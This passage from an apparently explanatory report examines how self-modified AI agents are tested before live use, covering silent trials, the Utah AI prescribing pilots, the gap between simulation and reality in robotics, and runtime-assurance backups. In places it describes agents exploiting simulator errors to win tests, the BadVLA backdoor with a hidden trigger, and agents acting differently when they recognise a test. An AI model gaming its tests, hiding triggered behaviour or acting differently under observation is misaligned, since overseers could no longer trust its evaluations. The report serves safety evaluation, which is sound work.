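One death changes the estimate by 31 percentage points, and a fourth survivor pushes it above 100%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but it still depends on three or four patients.

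The method works much better for small changes. If the new policy gives the high dose 25% of the time instead of 20%, the weights range only from about 0.7 to 3.1, and all 10,000 patients contribute. This could help with self-modified agents, because a candidate often differs only a little from its parent, and the parent can record the exact probability of each choice. The method doesn't help with a dose that the parent never gives.

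Even a large set of records can mislead if doctors had reasons for their treatment choices that they didn't record. For example, if they give high doses mainly to patients who look very ill, and the records don't mention how the patients looked, high doses will seem to cause deaths. Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, found the same difficulty in choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat. Most AI models in that field predict how patients will do under the care they actually receive, or whether a particular drug will harm them. Choosing between drugs requires a model that predicts how the same patient would do on each one, and Scridon and colleagues found no validated evidence for such models.

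A digital twin of a patient can have this fault too. People with diabetes take insulin just before meals, so their records often show glucose rising soon after a dose. A neural network could use that pattern to forecast glucose accurately, yet wrongly predict in simulation that a larger dose would raise glucose. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* proposes checking whether a twin responds plausibly to changes in insulin and food before anyone uses it to test treatment.

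Frost and colleagues measured the error in evaluating a new policy from records by also running the policy in a simulator. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second model on the records to predict a policy's results. The predictions were fairly accurate with the original records. With two-hour and four-hour blocks, the method predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times as good as the simulated doctor's, although the controllers actually did no better or worse.

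Grouping events into blocks of time can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's glucose jumps at 2:20 in the afternoon and a nurse raises the insulin at 2:40. With two-hour blocks, the usual method matches the nurse's decision with readings from noon to two, when glucose was normal. The jump then looks like a result of the extra insulin. In intensive care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block. They also reviewed 50 studies of learned treatment policies and found that 45 had tested their policies only on past records, two had used a simulator, and three had run a trial with patients.

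A further problem is that an agent's advice changes the hospital records it keeps learning from. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the patients it identifies early, and more of them survive. If the program then retrains on those records, it may wrongly learn that such patients are in little danger and stop warning about them.

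### Silent trials

In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the system receives live inputs but its output stays hidden. Suppose the ward's new dosing code relies on a blood test for kidney function. Past records list the result beside the time a nurse drew the blood, but on the ward it may arrive an hour later, after the agent has to choose a dose. For some patients, nobody orders the test. A silent trial would reveal both problems and show whether this month's patients resemble those in the records.

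Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester used a silent trial to prepare an AI system that reads chest X-rays. The system can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to choose which ones should move an X-ray to the front of the queue for a radiologist. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran the system on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024.

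Two months was too short to learn which of these patients had cancer, so the researchers measured how many cancers the system caught in a separate set of 1,282 older X-rays from people with confirmed lung cancer. For the silent trial, they assumed that 1% of patients, or 138 people, had a cancer visible on the X-ray.

| Abnormalities that make an X-ray urgent | Known cancers caught | Share of silent-trial X-rays made urgent | Estimated share of cancer-free X-rays left in the normal queue |
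|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% | 90.0% |
| 32 chosen by specialists | 95.9% | 21.6% | 79.1% |
| All 41 considered important | 97.3% | 37.9% | 62.7% |

The hospitals chose the list of 32. Compared with the shortest list, it would catch about seven more of the 138 assumed cancers and add about 1,500 urgent X-rays. About one urgent X-ray in 23 would show cancer. The hospitals needed the silent trial to make this choice, because they could not tell from the older cancer cases how many ordinary X-rays each list would mark as urgent. If nearly 38% of X-rays are urgent, moving them to the front of the queue helps much less.

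The 95.9% figure should be read more cautiously than the workload figures. The older set included only cancers where a radiologist had already reported something abnormal, so it can't show whether the system finds cancers that radiologists miss. The specialists also chose their list after seeing how common each abnormality was in the same two groups of patients. A new group would be a fairer test, for the same reason that an acceptance gate needs held-out cases. Staff of the companies that make the system and the platform it runs on co-wrote the paper.

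Bramley and colleagues' silent trial was safe for patients because nobody acted on the output, but for the same reason such a trial can't show whether patients with cancer would get a diagnosis sooner. In real use, radiologists might trust the system too much and look less carefully at X-rays it left in the normal queue, or they might start ignoring urgent labels after 22 out of 23 turned out not to be cancer. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate but stop helping patients because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. To find out whether a system improves patients' health, they recommend trials designed to measure cause and effect. A conventional randomised trial often takes years, and the developers may have replaced the model by then.

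A silent trial is also weaker for a treatment that involves a series of decisions. If the ward's agent recommends less insulin at noon but the doctor gives more, by one o'clock the agent is advising on a patient who has had the doctor's dose. The trial can compare the two noon decisions but can't show how the patient would have done that afternoon under the agent's plan. Testing new driving software on a recorded drive has the same limitation, because the recording doesn't respond to what the software does.

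A silent trial of a self-modified agent takes the least work when the candidate runs alongside its parent. The parent advises the doctors while the candidate works on the same patients without the doctors seeing its output, and a doctor later reviews the cases where the two differed. If they differ on 2% of 5,000 decisions, the doctor reviews 100 cases instead of 5,000, though this won't catch a mistake that both versions make. The hospital also needs a rule for when to show the candidate's output to the doctors during the trial, in case it detects an emergency that they and the parent have missed.

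### The Utah prescribing pilots

Once doctors or patients can see a system's output, the hospital can review every decision at first and reduce the checking as evidence builds up. Two trials in Utah's regulatory sandbox do this with prescriptions.

The first began in January 2026. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, AI from the company Doctronic may renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system may renew that class by itself. Reviewers then check a random sample of about 10% (Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*).

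The second is the Nolla Health acne trial, which Utah approved in October. Its AI writes first prescriptions, so it can't rely on an earlier doctor's judgement, but it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. In the trial's three stages, prescriptions are approved in advance for the first 100 patients, reviewed afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then reviewed in weekly samples.

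The second stage produces the same kind of evidence as the first but protects patients less. If the doctor finds a mistake a day later, the patient may already have used the cream. For acne, the harm will often be reversible, and the short list limits it further. Reviewing decisions only afterwards would be much harder to justify for the insulin agent, because an overdose can kill someone before the doctor opens the file.

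By the 3/*n* rule, error-free reviews would support these limits with 95% confidence:

| Decisions reviewed without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0%, or 1 in 34 | End of Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 | End of Doctronic's full review, for each class of drug |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 | End of Nolla's second stage |

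A system that makes a mistake with 1% of patients has a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 without one, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. The second stage therefore adds a lot of evidence about common mistakes, but neither stage provides much evidence about a dangerous reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. If Nolla's error rate were just under 0.6%, up to 60 of its next 10,000 patients could receive a wrong prescription.

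These figures assume that the doctor notices every mistake. If the doctor catches only 80%, the limit after 100 clean reviews rises from 3.0% to about 3.7%. Doctors who have approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may also read the next ten less carefully. The company could check whether reviewers are still paying attention by including a few deliberately faulty prescriptions and stopping them before they reach a patient.

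Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Even if that figure is correct, the system and the doctor would disagree on two or three of every 250 renewals. Somebody has to find out which was right in those cases, because a disagreement about timing matters much less than a missed drug interaction.

Reviewers who check a random sample of prescriptions find new faults slowly. If they check 10%, about 30 patients will receive a faulty prescription before the reviewers have a 95% chance of seeing one. The number is about the same whether the fault is common or rare, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but affects fewer patients each week. Thirty faulty prescriptions may be tolerable if they are for unsuitable acne creams, but not if they are for dangerous blood pressure drugs. Reviewers can do better by checking the riskiest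 cases more often, such as patients who take several other drugs.

Some doctors thought the Doctronic trial was moving too fast. On 20 April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state and strongly recommended suspending it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day. Utah approved the Nolla trial less than six months later.

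### What happens to the count when the model changes

If Nolla's AI changes after the 400th patient, the count should, strictly speaking, return to zero, like the warehouse robot's count of clean fetches. If the service treated 50 new patients a day, a version would need two days to complete the first stage, so a model that changed every night would never complete it. Doctors would have to approve every prescription for as long as the changes continued. That would be reasonable for a company that wanted both nightly changes and safe treatment, but it would remove most of the savings from automation.

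The state's agreement with Nolla relaxes the rules only for the service described in the company's proposal, which includes a safety protocol (Utah Department of Commerce). A large enough change could therefore take the service outside the agreement. Smaller changes are harder to handle. Correcting a spelling mistake in a message to patients shouldn't require 500 reviews, but adding a new rule for recognising rosacea, which can look like acne, probably should.

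Replaying old cases can let testers reuse some of the evidence from the parent's record. Suppose the parent treated 500 patients without an error, and the candidate writes the same prescriptions for the same cases. By the 3/*n* rule, we can be 95% confident that the parent makes mistakes in at most 0.6% of cases, and 95% confident that the candidate differs from it in at most 0.6%. The candidate can make a mistake only where the parent does or where the two differ, so its error rate is at most 1.2%, with at least 90% confidence. If the candidate differs in some of the 500 cases, a doctor can review those first.

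This argument fails if the agent used the 500 cases to develop the change, or if new patients differ from the old ones. It is also less useful for a change meant to make the agent behave differently. In that case, the candidate can run silently on new patients while the parent continues to prescribe, until doctors have reviewed enough of the candidate's decisions. The candidate could then start again at the first stage with some evidence to support it. A predetermined change control plan could set out this procedure.

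*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) discourages letting a medical system retrain and replace itself without human review, because its behaviour may change in ways that nobody has checked. The guide describes a system called VIOLA-AI that retrains quickly, but on new scans that radiologists have labelled and corrected.

An alternative is to test the process that makes the changes instead of each version. University of Virginia researchers did this in a six-month trial of an artificial pancreas, which links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. The trial's software adjusted each person's treatment settings every two weeks, and users could try changes on their own digital twin first (UVA Health's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins*, 2025). Among the 72 participants, time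 with glucose in the target range rose from 72% to 77%, a gain of more than an hour a day (UVA School of Medicine's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation*, 2026).

With an adjustment every two weeks, 72 people would go through about 900 new versions of their settings in six months. Like Waymo's crash record, the trial's result supports only the kind of change the procedure made, which was adjusting treatment settings. It provides little evidence about an agent that rewrites its dosing code.

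## Why success in simulation does not establish safety in use

A candidate can pass every simulated test and still hurt someone in use, and running more of the same tests may not reveal the danger. The simulator may represent the world inaccurately, and an agent that improves itself in simulation can come to depend on the inaccuracy. The tests may leave out the conditions that cause harm, and people may not behave as the testers expected.

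Some of the clearest measurements come from a desktop robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a digital twin of the arm and tested five control programs on the same 45 arrangements of household objects, both in the twin and on a real table. None of the programs had learned from real data collected on this setup.

| | Succeeds on the real arm | Fails on the real arm |
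|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 69 | 57 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 89 |

The programs succeeded in 126 of 225 simulated runs but only 79 real ones. Of the runs that succeeded in simulation, 55% also succeeded on the real arm.

### When the model is wrong

One of the biggest errors in Hickok's digital twin was the weight of a plastic bin. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and a run failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. The policy GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of the nine real ones. Weighing the real bin would have revealed the error, but someone would have had to think of checking its weight.

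Automatic tools can make such errors harder to notice. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) describes a system that builds a digital twin from a single video and uses a model that interprets images to estimate each object's mass and friction. Such a model may recognise a cardboard carton but can't detect whether it is full.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate, because a rope, for example, bends and slides at many points at once. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared real results with those from a standard simulator. The correlation was 0.649 for pushing a block but 0.237 for threading a rope, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

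The same paper describes a simulator for soft objects and tests it with some features removed. For block pushing, the correlation was 0.529 when the simulator's camera colours didn't match the real ones, and 0.905 when the colours matched but the physics was untuned. Physics mattered more for packing a toy, where the correlation was 0.805 without colour matching and 0.694 without physics tuning. Testers therefore can't assume that the most realistic physics will give the most accurate test.

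A test can completely exclude the delay caused by a model's computation. Hickok's best control program used a language model that wrote code to move the arm. The simulator paused while the model was computing, and on the real table the arm held still and the clock for the time limit stopped. Most tasks had a limit of 30 seconds of movement, but the median real run took 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the fastest policies. Such a delay matters little when the arm is reaching for a cup on a table, but a picker walking down an aisle would keep moving while the model computed.

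### How an agent comes to depend on the error

An error that makes little difference to an ordinary program can ruin one that an agent has optimised in the simulator. Suppose the warehouse robot holds a carton between two fingers. Each finger presses with force *F*, the carton has mass *m*, and the robot lifts it with upward acceleration *a*. Friction holds the carton as long as

2*μF* ≥ *m*(9.8 + *a*)

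Let *F* be 30 newtons and *m* be 2 kilograms. The simulator uses a friction coefficient *μ* of 0.5, but the coefficient for the real cartons is 0.4. The grip can therefore support 30 newtons in simulation and 24 in reality.

| Upward acceleration (m/s²) | Force needed | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 newtons | Holds | Holds |
| 2 | 23.6 newtons | Holds | Holds |
| 3 | 25.6 newtons | Holds | Drops |
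| 5 | 29.6 newtons | Holds | Drops |
| 6 | 31.6 newtons | Drops | Drops |

The simulator is wrong only for lifts between about 2.2 and 5.2 m/s². If the parent agent lifts cartons at 2 m/s², the error never appears. An agent that looks for the fastest lift that works in the simulator will choose about 5 m/s², because the simulated score is highest there, and the robot will drop every real carton.

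A simulated score is the real score plus an error, so a search for the highest simulated score favours candidates with large positive errors as well as those that are really good. The luckiest of 100 equal candidates also benefits from an error, but it loses that advantage on new test scenes. The fast lift would pass 200,000 new simulated scenes, because the friction would be wrong in all of them. Held-out cases from the same simulator therefore can't reveal this problem. Varying the friction could, if someone thinks to try a wide enough range.

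The same danger arises with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after a given movement, and sometimes whether the robot will succeed. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of successful robot movements, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early. They replayed the altered movements in a conventional simulator to find out which failed, then checked the world model's predictions.

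On one set of tasks, the model rated 79% of 484 failed movements as successes, but only about 70% of 1,196 successful ones. About 32% of the movements it rated as successes had failed, compared with 29% of the whole set. An agent that used only movements rated as successes would therefore fail slightly more often than one that chose at random from the whole set.

Xu and colleagues trained the model further on the failures and on altered movements that still worked. It then approved only 30% of the failed movements, and about 16% of the movements it approved were failures. Three more training runs did worse, and the worst still approved 43% of the failures. The repaired model also rejected 38% of the successful movements, compared with 31% for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. On another set of tasks, both the original and the repaired model approved fewer than 3% of the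 failures, but only because they rejected nearly everything, including more than 99% of the successes.

### Dangerous cases that nobody simulated

Even a perfect simulator can test only the cases it runs. Hickok cites earlier work in which policies that scored above 90% on the simulated LIBERO tasks fell below 30%, and sometimes to zero, after modest changes to the tests. Both versions were simulated, so the drop came from the choice of cases, not from a difference between simulation and reality.

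A large number of runs can hide a gap in what the simulation covers. If the simulated pickers always walk upright, a million encounters provide no evidence about how the agent will behave around a picker who kneels to retie a shoelace.

An attacker can also create a dangerous case. Singh and colleagues describe BadVLA, an attack that trains a hidden reaction into a vision-language-action policy. The robot works normally until a certain object comes into view, and then its movements change. Ordinary tests would miss the reaction unless they happened to include that object. If an agent downloads a compromised policy to improve itself, its usual tests might show only the improvement.

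### People respond to the system

In many uses, the result depends on people as well as on the machine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised study led from Oxford, measured how much people can affect the result. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

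| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots chose the right action no more often than those without, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. Information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

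Bean and colleagues then replaced each participant with a language model simulating that role. The chatbots did better with these simulated users than with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. The simulation also did not reproduce the variation among real people. Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting which combinations of chatbot and scenario would go badly. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The simulated users' failure to match real people is more relevant here, because developers still test agents with simulated users.

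Other experiments found similar problems in customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that simulated customers. The simulated customers made the work easier and raised the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so testers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

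People around a robot also adapt to it. If pickers learn that the robot always stops for them, they may start stepping in front of it to save time. A simulation based on how pickers walked before the robot arrived would not include this habit, and a safer robot might even encourage it.

A capable agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test.

### How engineers measure the gap

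To measure the gap, engineers run the same policies on matching tasks in simulation and on a real robot, and then compare the results. SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks published in 2024, established much of the method. According to Hickok, it showed that a carefully matched simulator can rank policies as real trials do. Most later studies report at least one of three measures:

- **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line.
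- **Spearman correlation** does the same for the policies' ranks, so it ignores how far apart they are.
- **Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV)**, which SIMPLER introduced, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, engineers find all the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and take the largest real difference in success. They then average these numbers over all the policies, counting zero for any policy with no mistakes.

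Suppose engineers test three versions of the warehouse robot:

| Version | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 60% |
| C | 75% | 55% |

The simulator ranks C ahead of B, but in real use B is better by five percentage points. The Spearman correlation is only 0.5, because swapping two of only three versions changes the ranking a lot. The Pearson correlation is 0.91. The MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03, because choosing C instead of B would reduce real performance only slightly. A report that gave only one of these numbers could make the simulator look excellent or poor, depending on the number chosen.

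Good agreement between simulated and real results in one laboratory may not carry over to another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies in the simulators SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, and compared the results with 1,115 runs on real robots. SIMPLER's results matched the real ones least well, as the first three rows below show. The other rows come from separate studies of newer simulators, including *MolmoSpaces* (2026), which compared its simulated picking tasks with 752 real trials.

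| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| SimFoundry | 0.91 | Not given | 0.018 |
| MolmoSpaces, picking | 0.96 | 0.98 | Not given |
| SO-101 Bench | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

Averages can hide a complete failure on one kind of test. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the ranking on real robots perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the lighting or the camera image. On real robots, unfamiliar objects lowered performance the most, followed by new layouts. In VLA-Arena, new layouts lowered performance much more than unfamiliar objects did, and SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects, so an engineer relying on either could easily fix the wrong weakness.

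The perfect ranking in *SO-101 Bench* is also uncertain. With only five policies and 45 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for its MMRV extends to 0.169, which is worse than SIMPLER's result in the table. The policies were also easy to tell apart, with real success rates from 16% to 64%. A self-modified agent and its parent may differ by only two or three percentage points, and a simulator that can rank policies that far apart may be no help in choosing between these two.

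### Learned world models as test environments

A learned world model can replace the simulator. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates the next camera image, and the policy responds to that image. Nobody has to measure friction or build a 3D copy of each object, because the model has learned from recordings what usually happens.

Some published results are better than those of conventional simulators. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in this way, using 100 hours of graphics processor time, and compared the results with a public ranking based on real robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies over 90 matched sessions. In both cases, a language model was used to classify the generated videos as successes or failures,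 so classification errors could add to errors in the videos.

World models can also generate successes that would not have happened. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models sometimes showed the task as finished even though the robot had failed to grasp the object. Based on the best-fit line for their results, a policy that always failed would have appeared to succeed about 9% of the time. *DreamTrue*'s improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

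World models can also underrate policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), an older world model scored the three best of eight policies 12 to 18 points too low, while the new model stayed within 7 points for all eight. But *PrimeSim* and *DreamTrue* both measured error against a conventional simulator. If a world model scores a policy 7 points higher than a simulator that already scores it 31 points too high, the total error is 38 points.

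A world model can also predict the success rate correctly while misrepresenting why the robot fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. In one example, a robot collecting laundry grasped a cloth and dropped it, but the generated video showed it reaching for the basket instead. Both runs failed, but an agent that learned from the video would try to correct its choice of target when the problem was its grip.

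The researchers also looked for small changes, such as moving an object slightly, that sharply lowered a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator. On one set of two-armed tasks, the world models underestimated the drop in 95.2% of these comparisons. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, because the tester most needs to know where safe operation ends.

Self-modified agents make the problem harder. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. A self-modified agent that has practised inside the model could do both. Zhou and colleagues do not count a change as physically grounded if it comes only from a learned world model.

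### Why the right ranking can hide the failure rate

Hickok's twin put all five control programs in the right order but overstated every one of their success rates.

| Control program | Simulated success | Real success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| Pi0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
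| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

No single correction for simulation error fits all five programs. Galaxea 0.5 leads GR00T N1.7 by 11 points in simulation but by 29 on the real arm. Engineers who had measured the error for the first four programs could not have predicted it for the fifth.

Hickok suggests treating a simulated success rate as an upper limit on the real one. This holds for the averages in this twin, but not for every simulator. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies succeeded in 50% and 55% of real trials but only 41% and 43.5% of simulated ones.

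Correlation is even less useful for rare accidents. Suppose three versions of the warehouse robot injure someone in 1, 2 and 3 of every million simulated fetches, and in 100, 200 and 300 of every million real ones. All the measures based on ranking and correlation would give perfect scores, but the simulated injury rates would be 100 times too low. The supervisor could use the ranking to choose the safest of the three, but would need the real rate to decide whether any of them should work near people.

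Most of these studies also ranked policies by how often they finished a task, and a robot that moves faster may finish more tasks but hit more people.

### Adding a few real trials to many simulated ones

Since simulated runs are cheap and real ones are trustworthy, engineers can combine them. One standard method, known to statisticians as a control variate, starts with a small number of paired trials and adjusts for how easy those scenes were:

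estimated real success = *R* + *λ*(*S*_all − *S*_paired)

*R* is the success rate in the real trials, *S*_paired is the simulated success rate on the same scenes, and *S*_all is the simulated success rate over a much larger set of scenes. *λ* reflects how well a simulated result predicts the real result for the same scene.

In Hickok's 225 pairs of real and simulated runs, for example, the real run succeeded in 55% of cases where the simulated run did, and in 10% where it did not. The best value of *λ* is the difference between these, or about 0.45. Galaxea 0.5 succeeded in 53% of its 45 real trials, 67% of the matching simulated runs, and about 61% of the 916 runs in the full simulated benchmark. The 45 scenes were therefore slightly easier than the full benchmark, and the estimate becomes 53% + 0.45 × (61% − 67%), or about 51%.

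The adjustment reduces the standard error only slightly, from about 7.4 to 6.6 points, as if there had been about 57 real trials instead of 45. Running a million simulations would hardly reduce it further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from scenes where the simulated and real outcomes differ. Subtracting the average gap, which is the same as setting *λ* to 1, would be slightly worse than ignoring the simulator. A simulator that predicted individual outcomes better would save many more real trials.

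The method assumes that the real trials are a fair sample of the conditions the robot will meet, that the simulated scenes come from the same mix of conditions, and that the same version of the robot runs in both settings. If testers choose 45 tidy tables, the formula gives a good estimate for tidy tables but not necessarily for cluttered ones.

A self-modified agent can easily break the last assumption. The gap that engineers measured for the parent may not apply to the candidate, particularly if the agent improved the candidate in that simulator. With the fast-lifting robot, paired trials of the parent would show no gap. Each important change to the robot's movements therefore needs new paired trials.

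The formula doesn't help with accidents that occur in neither the simulated nor the real trials. If nobody gets hurt in 45 real trials, the 3/*n* rule can exclude only injury rates above about 7%. The million simulated runs can lower that limit only if engineers have other reasons to trust the simulator about injuries.

### The weakest link

Singh and colleagues use grades to apply their rule that a safety claim is only as strong as its weakest evidence. A reviewer lists every kind of evidence that a safety claim can't do without and grades each one as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim *D* can then have at most the lowest grade on the list:

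*L*(*D*) = the minimum of *e*(*d*) over every necessary kind of evidence *d*

Here *e*(*d*) is the grade for one kind of evidence, and *L*(*D*) is the highest grade the claim can receive. Evidence that is too unclear to grade counts as absent.

Singh and colleagues apply this to the claim that a robot can safely share a workspace with people. The robot's vision-language-action policy succeeds in a large simulated test and in a comparison like SIMPLER's.

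| Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Recording what happened in each run | Strong |
| Control over the test conditions | Strong |
| Ability to run enough tests | Strong |
| Agreement with real robots on ordinary tasks | Moderate |
| Contact forces and the robot's physical response | Weak |
| Timing of commands on the real system | Weak |
| Behaviour under attacks and faults | Weak |

The claim is therefore weak. Running ten times as many simulations would only add to evidence that is already strong, and measuring the contact forces would not raise the overall grade unless the engineers also tested timing and attacks. The same evidence can support a narrower claim, for example, that one policy does better than another on ordinary tasks under the tested conditions.

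SIMPLER's rankings held up poorly in the later comparison, so even the moderate grade may be too high if nobody has checked the simulator against the particular robot. The grades are judgements, and careful reviewers could disagree about them.

The rule also sets only an upper limit, because a claim can be weaker than any single piece of its evidence. If a claim depends on three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three hold is about 73%. The rule is most useful for deciding what to test next, since it favours spending money on a force sensor over another million easy simulations.

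### What simulation does well

Defenders of simulation can still argue that it prevents harm by letting engineers reject bad versions cheaply and study events too dangerous to stage. For example, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared four kinds of policy on four tasks, both in a learned world model and on real robots. The simulated scores were slightly too high but strongly correlated with the real ones, and the paper recommends using them to pick good candidates without real trials. This is a favourable case for the world model because the test scenes resembled its training scenes.

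A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for rejecting bad versions. Suppose an agent writes 100 candidates, of which 10 are good. A simulator that rejects 80% of the bad ones and mistakenly rejects 20% of the good ones leaves 18 bad and 8 good candidates. Engineers then have to test 26 versions on a real robot instead of 100, and the share of good ones rises from 10% to 31%. Losing two good candidates matters little if the agent can quickly write more.

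Hickok's paired runs give some support to this. About 65% of the real runs failed, including 90% of those in scenes where the simulated run had failed and 45% of those where it had succeeded. The simulation was therefore fairly reliable at predicting failure but much less reliable at predicting success.

Simulation can also lead to the rejection of a useful policy. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 for general tasks but fell to 0.74 when tasks requiring precision were included. A gate based on that simulator would reject the policy. Such a rejection does little harm if the parent is safe, but serious harm if the candidate repairs a fault that is injuring people.

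Simulation is especially useful for testing dangerous events, because nobody should empty an insulin pump into a patient or send a child out from behind a van to find out what a new version of an agent does. If the simulated car hits the simulated child, engineers have a specific failure to investigate, and they can check the braking distance on a closed track with a dummy. They learn less if the car stops in time, because a real child might run faster or the real road might be wet.

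Simulation is best at filtering out unsafe versions when it includes the cause of the failure, when the agent has not tuned itself to that simulator, and when the versions that pass still undergo real tests. The fast-lifting robot's case does not meet the first two conditions, so the robot would pass the simulated tests. Engineers would discover the problem when it dropped its first real carton, ideally during a test in a locked cage.

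## First live operation: limited authority, backup controllers and rollback

A changed agent can pass every supervised trial and still have an undiscovered fault. Its operator therefore needs a simpler controller that can take over, limits on how much the agent controls and how many copies run at once, and a way to restore the old version. These precautions matter most in infrastructure, because nobody can switch off a power grid or a hospital's computers while engineers look for a bug.

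### When the backup takes over

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. Auto GCAS had saved 13 pilots by 2023, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). It contains no machine learning, which shows that a backup can be simple even when it protects a pilot or a complex program.

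A common design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a way to test new controllers and update control software safely (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). It combines an untrusted controller, a simple backup and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor lets the agent act only if the backup could still reach safety from the next state. For the warehouse robot, it would repeat these steps many times a second:

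1. The agent proposes an action, such as driving on at its present speed.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would put the robot a moment later.
3. From that predicted position and speed, the monitor simulates the backup controller braking to a stop.
4. If the simulated robot stops without getting too close to anyone, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup brakes now.

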